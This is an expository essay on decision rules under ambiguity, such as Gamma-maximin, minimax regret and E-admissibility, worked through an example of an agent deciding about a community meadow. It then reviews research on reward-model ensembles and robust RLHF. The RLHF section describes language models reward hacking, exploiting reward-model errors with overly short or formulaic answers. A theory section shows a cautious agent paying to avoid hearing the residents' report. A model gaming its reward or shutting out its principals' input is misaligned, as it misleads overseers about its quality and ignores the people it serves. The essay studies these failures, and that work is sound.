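Decision theorists often defend a rule by showing that it follows from simpler conditions on preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, do this for Gamma-maximin. They begin with an experiment suggested by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People often don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability distribution explains this, because it would have to give both black and red a probability below 0.5 in the second urn. Someone who considers a set of distributions and judges each bet by its lowest expected value would have these preferences.

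Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent's preferences fit the rule, for some set of probabilities, if and only if they meet five conditions. Three of these are standard. The agent can rank all acts consistently, its preferences have no sudden jumps, and it never ranks an act below another that is no better in any state of the world. The other two concern mixtures:

- Uncertainty aversion means that if two acts are equally good, a mix of them is at least as good as either.
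- Certainty-independence means that mixing two acts with the same constant act, one that has the same value in every state, does not change which is better.

Standard expected utility theory has a stronger independence condition, which covers mixing with any act. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken it because one act can hedge another. Suppose the council will toss a coin, open the meadow if it lands heads, and follow the agent's instruction if it lands tails. Telling the council to keep the meadow then gives an even mix of keeping and opening, worth 5 on every model. Telling it to wait gives an even mix of waiting and opening, worth 2.5 on the literal model. A Gamma-maximin agent that would have waited without the coin toss therefore tells the council to keep the meadow. The stronger condition forbids this reversal, but the weaker one allows it because opening is not a constant act.

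The theorem is a weaker argument for waiting than it may appear. An agent with a single prior also meets all five conditions, since its set has one member, so the equal-weight agent that keeps the meadow meets them too. The set in the theorem is whatever set fits the agent's preferences, and it need not match the models that a designer wrote down.

Statisticians also use worst-case rules when they distrust their likelihoods. Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, starts with one possibly wrong likelihood and every possible prior, then adds distributions within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of these. The best decision is an ordinary minimax decision with an exponentially tilted loss function, which gives large losses disproportionate weight. The method handles doubt about the prior separately, by searching for the least favourable one. An agent could handle small doubts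 about the literal model this way, but the designer would still have to choose how much divergence to allow.

John Milnor gave axioms for both worst-case payoffs and minimax regret in 1954. He considered an agent that has no probabilities for the possible states of the world, and in the meadow example the interpretation models can play the part of states. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, extend his results. The two rules share several axioms, including these:

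- The labels of the states don't matter, so no state gets special treatment.
- Listing a state twice changes nothing.
- A mix of two equally good acts is at least as good as either.

Puppe and Schlag derive the worst-case rule by adding certainty-independence and requiring that the ranking of two acts never change when a third becomes available. They derive minimax regret by requiring the stronger independence condition and letting a new act change the ranking only if it is the unique best act in some state.

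The council's coin toss shows what the stronger condition achieves. An agent that minimises its largest regret keeps the meadow when it has full control, and gives the same instruction when it controls only half of the outcome, because all its regrets are halved. In exchange, its preference between two acts can depend on which other acts are available. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats this dependence as a behavioural sign that the agent perceives ambiguity. He also extends one version of the axioms to choices in which the agent can randomise.

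The shared axioms are stronger than they look. In his proof for the worst-case rule, Milnor first shows that only an act's highest and lowest values can matter. An act worth 0, 0 and 10 on three models is exactly as good as one worth 0, 10 and 0, because under one of the axioms the models' labels don't matter. An even mix of the two acts is worth 0, 5 and 5, and must be at least as good as either. Since only the highest and lowest values can matter, lowering the highest from 10 to 5 does no harm, and similar steps show that only the lowest value counts. The argument depends on the axiom about labels, which an agent has a reason to reject if it thinks literal reporting even slightly more likely than bargaining.

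### Permitting several acts

E-admissibility and maximality suit an agent that does not want to treat the worst model as special. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, compares both rules with Gamma-maximin. Isaac Levi, who developed E-admissibility, is a co-author. The paper's first example has the same structure as the meadow case. Two options pay 1 or 0 in opposite states, a third always pays 0.4, and the probability of each state is between 0.25 and 0.75. The third option is the only one that is best under Gamma-maximin and the only one that is not E-admissible. All three options are maximal.

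The case for E-admissibility is that an agent should choose an act that is best according to some probability distribution it has not ruled out. In the committee analogy, every member would prefer some other act to the fence, though they disagree about which. Schervish and colleagues note that Leonard Savage defended an early version of the rule for groups that decide together. The rule also respects a form of independence, since combining two acts that are not E-admissible can't produce one that is.

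But an agent may have good reason to choose a compromise that nobody ranks first. The fence would fail the test even if it were worth 4.9, while opening the meadow passes even though it could be worth as little as 1. A committee might sensibly agree on such a fence to avoid the worst result for any of its members. This defence of the fence fails, however, if the committee can also toss a coin and stand by the result, because it can then get 5 on every model.

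Walley's case for maximality rests on his definition of preference, in which an agent prefers b to a if it is willing to give up some positive amount to have b instead. The agent should be willing to do this only if the lower expectation of the difference, b − a, is above zero, which requires b to be better under every member of the set. For the meadow, no trade meets this standard unless the agent can randomise. Walley also proved that the two rules permit the same acts when the agent can choose any mix of its options and the credal set is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every average of its members.

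The boundary can also matter for Gamma-maximin. Suppose the posteriors of K include every value above 0.4 and up to 0.9, but not 0.4 itself. Waiting is worth 4, and keeping the meadow is worth more than 4 under every member, so waiting is not maximal. But the lower expectation of keeping is also 4, so a Gamma-maximin agent that uses only lower expectations is indifferent between the two.

Schervish and colleagues prove that if an agent using any of these three rules prefers each bet in a finite collection to not betting, the collection is not certain to lose money. This is a useful minimum requirement, but it does not help to decide between the rules because all three meet it.

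An agent that follows E-admissibility or maximality often still has to choose among several acts. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that this leads to paralysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his objection overlooks one reason people adopt sets of probabilities, which is to represent cases in which they can't compare their options. Being unable to compare two acts is different from finding them equally good. If keeping the meadow became worth 0.1 more on every model, that would break a tie, but opening would still be better on the contrary model.

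The agent still has to do something, so it needs a second criterion. In Levi's theory, the agent first finds the E-admissible acts and may then compare them by what he calls security. If the agent measures security by the lowest expected value, it keeps the meadow, since 3 is more than 1. If it uses the worst possible outcome instead, both acts score 0 and it needs a third criterion. The first step also affects the choice, because an agent that compares the lowest expected values of all the maximal acts, instead of only the E-admissible ones, puts up the fence.

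### A common scale for rival values

All the calculations so far assume that a unit of value under K is worth the same as a unit under O, and so do the theorems. Gilboa and Schmeidler use one utility function for all the probabilities in the set, Schervish and colleagues assume that the agent's values are settled, and Troffaes expresses every gain on a scale that does not depend on the state. But in the meadow example, the agent is uncertain about values themselves.

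Nothing in the evidence fixes the scale. Doubling all the values under one hypothesis, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which act is best under that hypothesis. Yet either change can affect what the agent does when it considers K and O together:

| Change to all values under O | Gamma-maximin | Minimax regret | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | Keep | Keep |
| Doubled | Wait | Open | Open |
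| Halved | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Raised by 2 | Keep | Keep | Keep |

For instance, if the values under O double, keeping the meadow when residents are bargaining is worse than opening it by 11 instead of 4. The largest regrets become 11 for keeping, 7 for opening and 7.2 for waiting. An agent with a single prior has the same problem, so it does not come from refusing to weight the models.

A further difficulty with gamma-maximin is that it depends on where each hypothesis puts zero. Adding 2 to every value under O doesn't change the differences between the acts or the regrets. But the lower expectations are now 4.4 for keeping and 4.2 for waiting, so the agent takes down the fence. To use this rule, the agent has to compare how good things are under different hypotheses, as well as how much is at stake.

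Suppose one act is worth 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, and another is worth 1 in a recession and 10 in a boom. Someone who looks only at the lowest payoff picks the second act. If every possible payoff in a recession is below every possible payoff in a boom, she never takes the boom into account. Puppe and Schlag prove that Milnor's axioms then no longer single out the worst-case rule, since a person who ignored recessions whenever a boom was possible would also satisfy them. The axioms for minimax regret have a similar problem, even though regret depends only on differences within each state. Both sets of axioms single out a rule only if the ranges of payoffs in different states overlap.

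A designer could give the best act under each hypothesis a value of 10 and the worst a value of 0, as the meadow example does. This makes the numbers comparable by treating every hypothesis as equally important. That might be a mistake for the meadow, because opening it could destroy something irreplaceable if K is true, while keeping it closed might only deprive people of a place for picnics if O is true. Comparing these losses takes a moral judgement that neither hypothesis contains.

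### Caution as a moral judgement

Choosing between the rules takes moral judgement too. Compared with waiting, keeping the meadow is worth 1 less if the residents are bargaining and 5 more if they mean what they say. A Gamma-maximin agent gives up the possible gain of 5 to avoid the possible loss of 1. This may seem right to someone who thinks doing harm is much worse than failing to do good, but too cautious to someone who thinks the two matter equally. Troffaes concludes that the right rule depends at least partly on the decision maker's goals.

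The circularity from earlier sections therefore partly returns, because the agent needs a view about how to act when it might be doing wrong. It could ask the residents how careful to be, but their answer would be more moral evidence. Residents who want to delay the opening of the meadow also have a reason to ask for caution, whatever they think about caution in general. A softer rule such as Hurwicz's, which takes a weighted average of an act's best and worst values, requires the agent to justify the weight too.

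One reply is that the agent does not need to decide which rule is right when the rules agree. Suppose its only doubt is represented by contaminating the literal model with an ε of 0.1. The posterior of K is then between 0.81 and 0.91, so keeping the meadow is worth at least 8.1 and opening it at most 1.9, and every rule selects keeping. The rules can also agree when the models disagree about which act is best. The milder contrary model puts K at 0.45, which makes opening the best act on that model. But keeping has the highest lower expectation (4.5) and the smallest maximum regret (1), and equal weights also favour it. Keeping is also E-admissible and maximal, so every rule permits it.

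In the original example, all the rules except Gamma-maximin permit keeping the meadow. This is some reason to keep it, but an agent that counted rules would give them equal weight, and the result could change if the designer added more cautious ones. Agreement among the rules also doesn't protect the agent if the designer left the correct model out of the set.

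## What caution costs, in theory and in language-model training

An agent is conservative when it gives up expected value to guard against models that may be wrong. With equal weights on the three meadow models, keeping the meadow has an expected value of 5.67 after the report "keep". A Gamma-maximin agent, which compares acts by their lowest expected value, instead puts up the fence, which has an expected value of 4. It gives up 1.67 in expected value to raise its lowest expected value from 3 to 4.

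The loss from caution depends on weights the agent has declined to give. The better of keeping and opening is worth between 5 and 9, depending on the weights, so the loss is between 1 and 5.

The agent also takes this loss every time. Suppose it manages a hundred such meadows for different communities, and each community says "keep". If the models are weighted equally, fencing all hundred meadows loses about 167. Fencing them all does better than keeping them only if most of the communities are bargaining, which may seem unlikely if their motives vary. But a set without weights can't represent how unlikely that is, so the worst case is still that all hundred are bargaining.

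### When caution sets in

An agent that mostly trusts the literal model will keep the meadow if its doubts are small enough. We can calculate how small using epsilon-contamination, which mixes a trusted model with a share ε of any model at all.

As before, the lowest posterior of K after "keep" is 0.9 × (1 − ε). It comes from contamination that never produces "keep" if K is true and always does if O is true. The reverse contamination gives the highest posterior, so the range is:

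0.9 × (1 − ε) ≤ P(K after "keep") ≤ 0.9 + 0.1 × ε

The lowest expected value of keeping the meadow is therefore 9 × (1 − ε). A Gamma-maximin agent keeps it until that value falls below 4, when ε exceeds 5/9 (about 0.56).

Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Keeping has its largest shortfall at the lowest posterior, where it is worth 9 − 9ε and opening is worth 1 + 9ε, which is 18ε − 8 more. Waiting has its largest shortfall at the highest posterior, where keeping is worth 9 + ε, which is 5 + ε more than waiting. Keeping's largest shortfall is smaller than waiting's as long as ε is below 13/17, or about 0.76.

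The value of the fence matters as much as the size of the set:

| Value of waiting | Gamma-maximin agent waits if ε is above | Minimax-regret agent waits if ε is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

A worst-case rule does not by itself stop an agent from acting. With a fence worth 4, arbitrary reporting has to replace more than half of the literal model before the agent stops keeping the meadow. With a fence worth 8, a small doubt is enough to change its choice, but the agent also loses little by waiting.

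A similar calculation works for an agent that uses a range of values for β, which measures how reliably people report what is right. If the top of the range is 2.2, as on the literal model, a Gamma-maximin agent keeps the meadow as long as the bottom is above −0.41, and a minimax-regret agent keeps it as long as the bottom is above −1.1. The contrary model's β of −0.85 lies between these two thresholds, so the rules disagree about the meadow.

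More evidence can also cause paralysis. If the agent contaminates the model of the whole sequence of reports instead of each report separately, a long run of "keep" reports lowers the lowest posterior of K, as before. With an ε of 0.1, the agent keeps the meadow after one "keep" report under both Gamma-maximin and minimax regret. After 25 "keep" reports in a row, the lowest posterior of K is about 0.39 and the Gamma-maximin agent puts up the fence. The minimax-regret agent puts it up after 35.

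These thresholds all depend on waiting having the same value whether K or O is true, which it rarely does. If residents need the land to grow food, each season it stays fenced harms them. Suppose waiting is still worth 4 if K is true but only 1 if O is true. Waiting is then worth 3.7 on the literal model, 2.5 on the noise model and 1.9 on the contrary model. The lowest value, 1.9, is below the 3 for keeping the meadow, so even a Gamma-maximin agent keeps it. Entering a 4 in both columns is already a moral judgement about the harm of delay, but it is easy to overlook because doing nothing can look like declining to judge.

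### Softer rules

Several rules lie between the plain average and the worst case. Each requires something from the agent that the report "keep" does not supply.

In the rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, a weight α measures the agent's optimism:

score(a) = α × highest expected value + (1 − α) × lowest expected value

The agent scores 3 + 6α for keeping the meadow and 4 for waiting, so it keeps the meadow if α is above 1/6. If its doubt takes the form of contamination, it waits only when ε is above 5 ÷ (9 − 10α). Increasing α from 0 to 0.1 raises this threshold from 0.56 to 0.63, and if α is 0.4 or more, the agent never waits.

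However, an agent that uses this rule ignores every model between the extremes. It would give keeping the same score if the noise model were removed, or if ten models were added on which keeping is worth 3.5. It can also refuse to hedge. Tossing a fair coin between keeping and opening is worth 5 on every model, but an agent with an α above 1/3 would rather keep the meadow outright and risk getting 3.

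Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, take every model into account. The agent calculates an act's expected value on each model, passes it through a function φ, and averages the results with weights μ:

score(a) = sum over m of μ(m) × φ(E(a under m))

If φ bends downwards, a fall in value on one model matters more than an equal rise on another. One such function is φ(x) = −exp(−θx), where a larger θ means more caution. With equal weights and a θ of 0.5, keeping the meadow is as good as a guaranteed value of 4.5, so the agent keeps it. It would wait only if θ were above about 0.96. As θ grows without limit, the rule approaches Gamma-maximin.

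An advantage of the smooth rule over a worst-case rule is that it separates how likely the agent thinks each model is from how much the agent dislikes not knowing which is right. If the contrary model gets a weight of only 0.1 and the other two share the rest equally, θ has to exceed about 2.25 before the agent waits. But the agent needs a weight for every model, and it adopted a set because it had no basis for those weights. It also has to justify its choice of θ.

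Brian Hill's *Confidence and Decision* (2013) requires less caution. The agent arranges its probability distributions in nested sets. The smallest set reflects all the agent's judgements, even those it holds with little confidence. The largest reflects only the judgements the agent is most sure of, so it rules out the fewest distributions. The higher the stakes, the larger the set the agent must use. In the meadow example, the smallest set might contain only the literal model, the next might add the noise model, and the largest might add the contrary one. Keeping the meadow has a lowest value of 9 in the smallest set and 5 in the next, so the agent keeps it in both cases. It puts up the fence only if the stakes call for the largest set.

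People often treat far-fetched worries in a similar way, ignoring them when choosing lunch and taking them seriously when building a bridge. But the agent has to rank the models, and a resident who suspects her neighbours of bargaining might rank the contrary model first. The agent also has to measure the stakes, which is hard when K and O have no common scale of value.

Under a percentile criterion, the agent chooses the act with the highest value it can guarantee with a stated probability. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) applies this criterion to agents that plan with uncertain rewards or uncertain effects of their actions. With equal weights on the meadow models, an agent that requires a guarantee with probability 0.9 can't ignore any of them, so it waits. If it requires only probability 0.6, it can ignore the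 worst model for each act. Keeping and opening then both guarantee 5, so the agent is indifferent between them.

That tie is a concern because the agent disregards each option's value on its worst model, which is only 1 for opening and 3 for keeping. The agent could instead average over the worst cases, a criterion known as conditional value at risk. Over the worst two thirds of the weight, keeping averages 4 and opening averages 3, so keeping ties with the fence. An agent that averages over a smaller share of the weight waits, and one that averages over a larger share keeps the meadow. The agent again needs weights, and it also needs a reason for choosing that share.

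### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have tested worst-case rules in language-model training. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If this training goes too far, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, because the language model has learned to exploit mistakes in the reward model. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. A group of reward models used together, called an ensemble, might be harder to exploit than a single one.

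Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained five smaller reward models on its preferences and compared three ways of combining their scores for an answer:

- the average score
- the lowest score
- the average score minus λ × the variance of the scores

In one set of tests, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to a prompt and the ensemble picked the one with the highest combined score. The gold score of the chosen answer was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model. When Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people, the gain was up to about 75%. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance prevented over-optimisation in both cases, but averaging the scores did not when the labels were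 noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious objectives reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger and noticeably lowered performance. Caution therefore did not lower performance in these experiments and often improved it, though Coste and colleagues acknowledge that taking the lowest score can hurt performance.

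Their objectives differ from the rules for the meadow in ways that affect how much value is lost to caution. Gamma-maximin judges a whole plan by the one model that is worst for it, whereas taking the lowest score for each answer allows a different reward model to be the worst each time. This is more pessimistic. In the same way, using a separate worst case for each of the two results lowered the value of the meadow coin toss from 5 to 2.

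The variance penalty can also lower an act's score when its value on one model rises. Keeping the meadow is worth 9, 5 and 3 on the three models. With a λ of 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues when picking answers, it scores 2.6. If its value on the literal model fell from 9 to 5, it would score 3.9. The agent would then prefer an act that is worse on one model and no better on the others, which no rule in the previous section allows. Their experiments used a different scale from this example, so it does not show that the same thing happened there.

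The more important difference is that the ensemble had no counterpart to the noise or contrary model. Coste and colleagues trained all five reward models with the same method on the same labels, including the reversed ones. Each was trained as if a label were evidence that the chosen answer was better. Only the random seed differed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

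Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that changing the random seed matters more in pretraining than in fine-tuning. They pretrained five language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned five reward models from each, giving 25 for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed worked better than those that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and both worked better than single reward models.

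Taking the lowest score worked worse than taking the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation. No ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers. The members of each ensemble shared the mistakes behind these habits, so even their lowest score was too high. The meadow agent makes the same kind of error if it leaves out the conflicting model and is reassured because the rest agree.

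Eisenstein and colleagues also had to decide where to put zero. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt reveal only differences in score, so adding any constant to all of a reward model's scores for that prompt fits the comparisons equally well. This makes the lowest score across models meaningless. They therefore trained the models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero, which gives the models a common zero by convention, much as the meadow example does by assigning 0 to the worst act under each hypothesis.

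A mirror model, which is a reward model trained on reversed labels, would ideally score each answer −r where the original scores it r. If an ensemble averaged the two scores, every answer would get zero and the language model would learn nothing. If it took the lower score, every answer would get −|r|, which is highest when r is zero, so the language model would aim for answers that the original reward model rated neither good nor bad. Including a complete reversal would therefore make training too cautious to be useful, which may be one reason to vary seeds instead.

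Later variants are mostly attempts to make ensembles use fewer computing resources or to make them more varied. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), some share most of one network among several reward models, some give each member a small set of trainable additions, and some average the parameters of models trained under different conditions. Averaging leaves a single reward model, so the developer can no longer take the worst case across a set.

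### Robust rewards and robust regret

Another approach, reward-robust training, allows for errors in the reward model by using an objective that still works well when the learned scores change. The simplest version, worst-case value, trains the language model to do as well as possible under the least favourable scores in a set. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is the wrong objective because a low score matters less if every available answer would have scored badly. They instead minimise the largest regret, which is the gap between a policy's value and that of the best policy under the same scores.

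The set in their method contains every list of true scores whose total distance from the learned scores, added up over the possible answers to a prompt, is at most δ. Let rᵢ be the learned score of answer i and πᵢ the probability that the language model gives that answer. The two objectives are then:

worst-case value = sum of πᵢ × rᵢ − δ × (largest πᵢ)

worst-case regret = δ + largest value of (rᵢ − δ × πᵢ) − sum of πᵢ × rᵢ

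In the first formula, the penalty depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which answer the reward model ranks highest. In the second, an answer adds to the regret if it scores highly but the language model rarely gives it.

Suppose two answers have learned scores of 1 and 0, and δ is 2. A developer who maximises worst-case value gives each answer a probability of 0.5. One who minimises worst-case regret gives the first answer a probability of 0.75. If the first answer deserves 3 instead of 1, or the second deserves 2 instead of 0, this second policy falls short of the best choice by 0.75. The even split falls short by 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

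Wang and colleagues prove that if the true scores rank the answers in the same order as the learned scores, minimising regret yields at least as much true value as maximising the worst case. In the example, when the true scores are 1 and 0, minimising regret yields 0.75 and the even split that maximises the worst case yields 0.5. But if the true order is reversed, minimising regret yields 0.25, while the even split still yields 0.5. The theorem therefore supports minimising regret for someone who already trusts the feedback to rank the answers correctly.

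To apply the idea, Wang and colleagues modified GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to a prompt and favours those scoring above the group's average. They added a bonus for answers with high scores and low probabilities, and increased δ as the language model moved away from its starting point. The language model had 0.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They averaged the results over five seeds and reported each method's highest gold score as an improvement over the original model:

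| Training method | Highest gold score | Training score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regret, spread bonus and growing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO, another standard method | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Robust regret, bonus for one answer only | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, average minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

In this experiment, plain worst-case caution reached a gold score 0.48 below that of GRPO, which took no precautions against errors in the reward model. This supports the argument against worst-case value. The evidence for regret is weaker, because the simpler version of the regret method also did worse than GRPO and PPO. The winning version needed a spread bonus and a growing δ, and Wang and colleagues chose its settings from a grid of 20 combinations. The worst-case method had a fixed δ, so some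 of the gap between it and the winning version may come from differences in tuning.

The gold scores also come from another reward model, not from people. Wang and colleagues used this gold model to label training data for the reward model and to choose settings, though not to update the language model directly. An advantage measured by the gold model might shrink under a different evaluator.

These ensembles did poorly, unlike those of Coste and colleagues. Wang and colleagues built theirs from five small networks that differed in design as well as seed but learned from the same labelled pairs. The other methods used a single reward model that was a different network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining scores. Wang and colleagues also tried taking the lowest score but did not report the result.

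The value of protecting against over-optimisation depended on how often the reward model agreed with the gold model. In the main experiment, they agreed on 85.7% of pairs. With a reward model that agreed on 73.6%, over-optimisation was worse and the methods differed more. With one that agreed on 95.2%, most methods performed similarly because there was little error left to guard against.

Each member of this set is a variation on the scores of one learned reward model, and none represents a different interpretation of people's choices. If δ is large enough, some members reverse the order of the answers to a prompt. But the worst case can differ from prompt to prompt, so it doesn't capture the possibility that people are bargaining throughout. An agent that believed the contrary model would expect errors in the same direction across many prompts, so it could not rely on them to cancel out.

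### Preference sources that can be wrong

Disagreement can also come from the people or programs that supply the feedback. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that receives labels from M sources in each of K rounds. Each source compares the learner's behaviour with a fixed reference, and may judge by a reward function that differs somewhat from the true one. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

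Shi and colleagues add up, over all rounds, how far each source's probability of preferring the learner's behaviour departs from the ideal one. They assume that this total is at most ω for every source. Regret in their paper is the learner's total shortfall over the K rounds, compared with the best policy. If the learner knows how its environment works, then apart from factors that depend on the complexity of the problem, their algorithm guarantees:

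total regret ≤ about √(K ÷ M) + ω

They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Extra sources reduce the first term, because random errors average out, but they don't reduce the second.

A learner that pools all the labels and treats them as correct can do far worse, with a regret of about ω × √K. With 10,000 rounds, 4 sources and an ω of 10, and ignoring constants, the careful algorithm's regret is about 50 + 10 = 60, whereas the pooling learner's can reach about 1,000. The careful algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to rounds in which its remaining candidate reward functions differ widely.

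In practice, the learner doesn't know ω and has to guess an upper limit. If the guess is too low, the guarantee may fail. If it is too high, the guess replaces ω in the bound, so the regret bound grows by one unit for each extra unit of protection. But for guesses up to about √(K ÷ M), which is 50 in the example, the first term of the bound is at least as large as the second, so protection at most roughly doubles the bound. Shi and colleagues suggest this level as a default, a rare case in which theory indicates how cautious a learner can reasonably be.

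This method is the closest of these to the meadow example, because the sources differ in what their labels mean. But the learner doesn't hold a separate interpretation model for each possibility, and its protection depends on the total error staying small. If K is true, a resident who fits the contrary model says "keep" with probability 0.3, and one who fits the literal model does so with probability 0.9. The gap is 0.6 per round, which adds up to 6,000 over 10,000 rounds. When ω grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does here, no algorithm can guarantee that the learner's average shortfall will shrink.

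## Inconsistent choices over time and between menus

The previous section described drawbacks of caution that arise after the evidence is in. An agent that also plans ahead has another problem, called dynamic inconsistency. It prefers one plan beforehand and departs from it later, though nothing unforeseen has happened. The examples in this section leave out coin tosses, so the meadow agent can only keep the meadow, open it or wait.

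### Paying not to hear a report

Before any report, the probability of K is 0.5 on all three interpretation models. On each model, keeping the meadow and opening it are both worth 5, and waiting is worth 4. A Gamma-maximin agent, which ranks options by their lowest expected value across the models, is therefore willing to keep the meadow.

After the report "keep", the agent waits, as before. After "open", the lowest values are 1 for keeping, 3 for opening and 4 for waiting, so it waits again. If the agent foresees this, it values deciding now at 5 and deciding after the report at 4, so it would give up as much as 1 unit of value to stop the community from telling it anything.

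The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with a single prior never has a reason to do this. As Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, explains, the theorem requires that the evidence costs nothing and does not change what the agent values. Writing e for a possible report and a for an act, the two values to compare are:

value of deciding after the report = sum over e of P(e) × [max over a of E(a given e)]

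value of deciding now = max over a of [sum over e of P(e) × E(a given e)]

Hearing the report can't lower the value an agent expects, because the agent can still choose the act it would have chosen without it. With equal weights on the meadow models, the agent keeps the meadow after "keep" and opens it after "open". It expects about 5.67 either way, so the report is worth 0.67 to it. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the agent mostly distrusts the residents, so it does the opposite of what they say and expects 5.4, which is still more than it would expect without the report.

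Good's theorem also holds for each member of the credal set taken alone. Someone sure of the literal model could follow the report and expect 9, and someone sure of the contrary model could do the reverse and expect 7. On the noise model, the report makes no difference. The loss comes from the fence, which on every model is worth less than keeping the meadow. An agent that gives up 0.9 to avoid the report ends up with 4.1, although it could have heard the report, ignored it and had 5.

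Maximality, which permits any act that no single alternative beats on every model, allows all three acts after either report. An agent that gives up 0.5 to avoid the report can say that it might otherwise have put up the fence, but it could also have listened. Molinari finds the same result for White's coin, which has a claim on one side and its negation on the other. A bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $90 on tails is worth $5 before the agent sees how the coin landed. After the agent sees it, the probability of heads could be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent may accept or decline the bet. Molinari cites a result by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele that, under one extension of maximality to sequences of choices, accepting free evidence is always permitted.

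Molinari also proposes testing whether an agent values evidence by asking whether it defers to its better-informed self as it would to an expert. If deference means that the agent's current range of probabilities must match the range it expects to have later, an agent whose range dilates does not defer. Molinari formulates two weaker principles and proves that agents with credal sets satisfy both. This answers the objection that such agents don't respect evidence, but the meadow agent could satisfy both principles and still pay not to hear the report.

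### Minimax regret and the abandoned plan

An agent that minimises its largest regret departs from its plans in a different way. Before the report, it can compare complete plans, which specify what to do after each possible report. Each report has probability 0.5 on every model, so a plan's value on a model is the average of its values after "keep" and "open". The best plan is worth 9 on the first model, 5 on the second and 7 on the third.

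| Plan | Value on the literal, noise and contrary models | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the meadow whatever the report | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Follow the report | 9, 5, 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Keep after "keep", wait after "open" | 6.5, 4.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Wait whatever the report | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Do the opposite of the report | 1, 5, 7 | 1 | 8 |

The agent therefore plans to keep the meadow after "keep" and to wait after "open". The plan to wait after "keep" and open after "open" does equally well. But if the report is "open", the largest regrets become 4 for opening, 5 for waiting and 8 for keeping, so the agent opens the meadow. It ends up following the report, a plan it had ranked lower beforehand.

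Compared with following the report, the original plan lowers the regret on the contrary model from 4 to 3.5 and raises the regret on the literal model from 0 to 2.5. This is a good exchange while both reports are still possible, because the literal model's regret is zero after "keep". Once the agent hears "open", it no longer counts that zero, so waiting has a regret of 5 on the literal model, while opening has a regret of only 4 on the contrary model.

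However, this agent would not pay to avoid the report. Its largest regret is 4 whether it expects to follow the report or refuses to listen and keeps the meadow, so paying would only leave it worse off.

### How an unchosen option changes the choice

Minimax regret has another inconsistency, called menu dependence, which doesn't involve time. The agent's choice can change when someone adds an option that the agent then rejects.

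Suppose a developer proposes a road across the meadow. The road is worth −4 if K is true and 16 if O is true. After the report "keep", the road is worth −2 on the literal model, 6 on the noise model and 10 on the contrary model. Adding this option raises the best available value from 5 to 6 on the noise model and from 7 to 10 on the contrary model, but leaves it at 9 on the literal model.

| Act | Values on the literal, noise and contrary models | Largest regret without the road | Largest regret with the road |
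|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 9, 5, 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Open | 1, 5, 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait | 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Build the road | −2, 6, 10 | – | 11 |

The agent used to keep the meadow. Now it waits, though nobody has told it anything new about the meadow, the residents or the fence. It would also choose keeping the meadow over any one of the other three acts in a choice between the two, but it does not choose keeping when all four acts are available.

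Adding the road doesn't change a Gamma-maximin agent's choice, since the road's lowest value is −2 and waiting is still worth 4. Under E-admissibility, which permits any act that is best on at least one model, the road replaces opening on the list of permitted acts. This dependence on the menu is milder than under minimax regret, where an added option can bring back an act the rule had excluded, as the fence example shows. Under E-admissibility, an added option can remove other acts from the list but can't bring any back.

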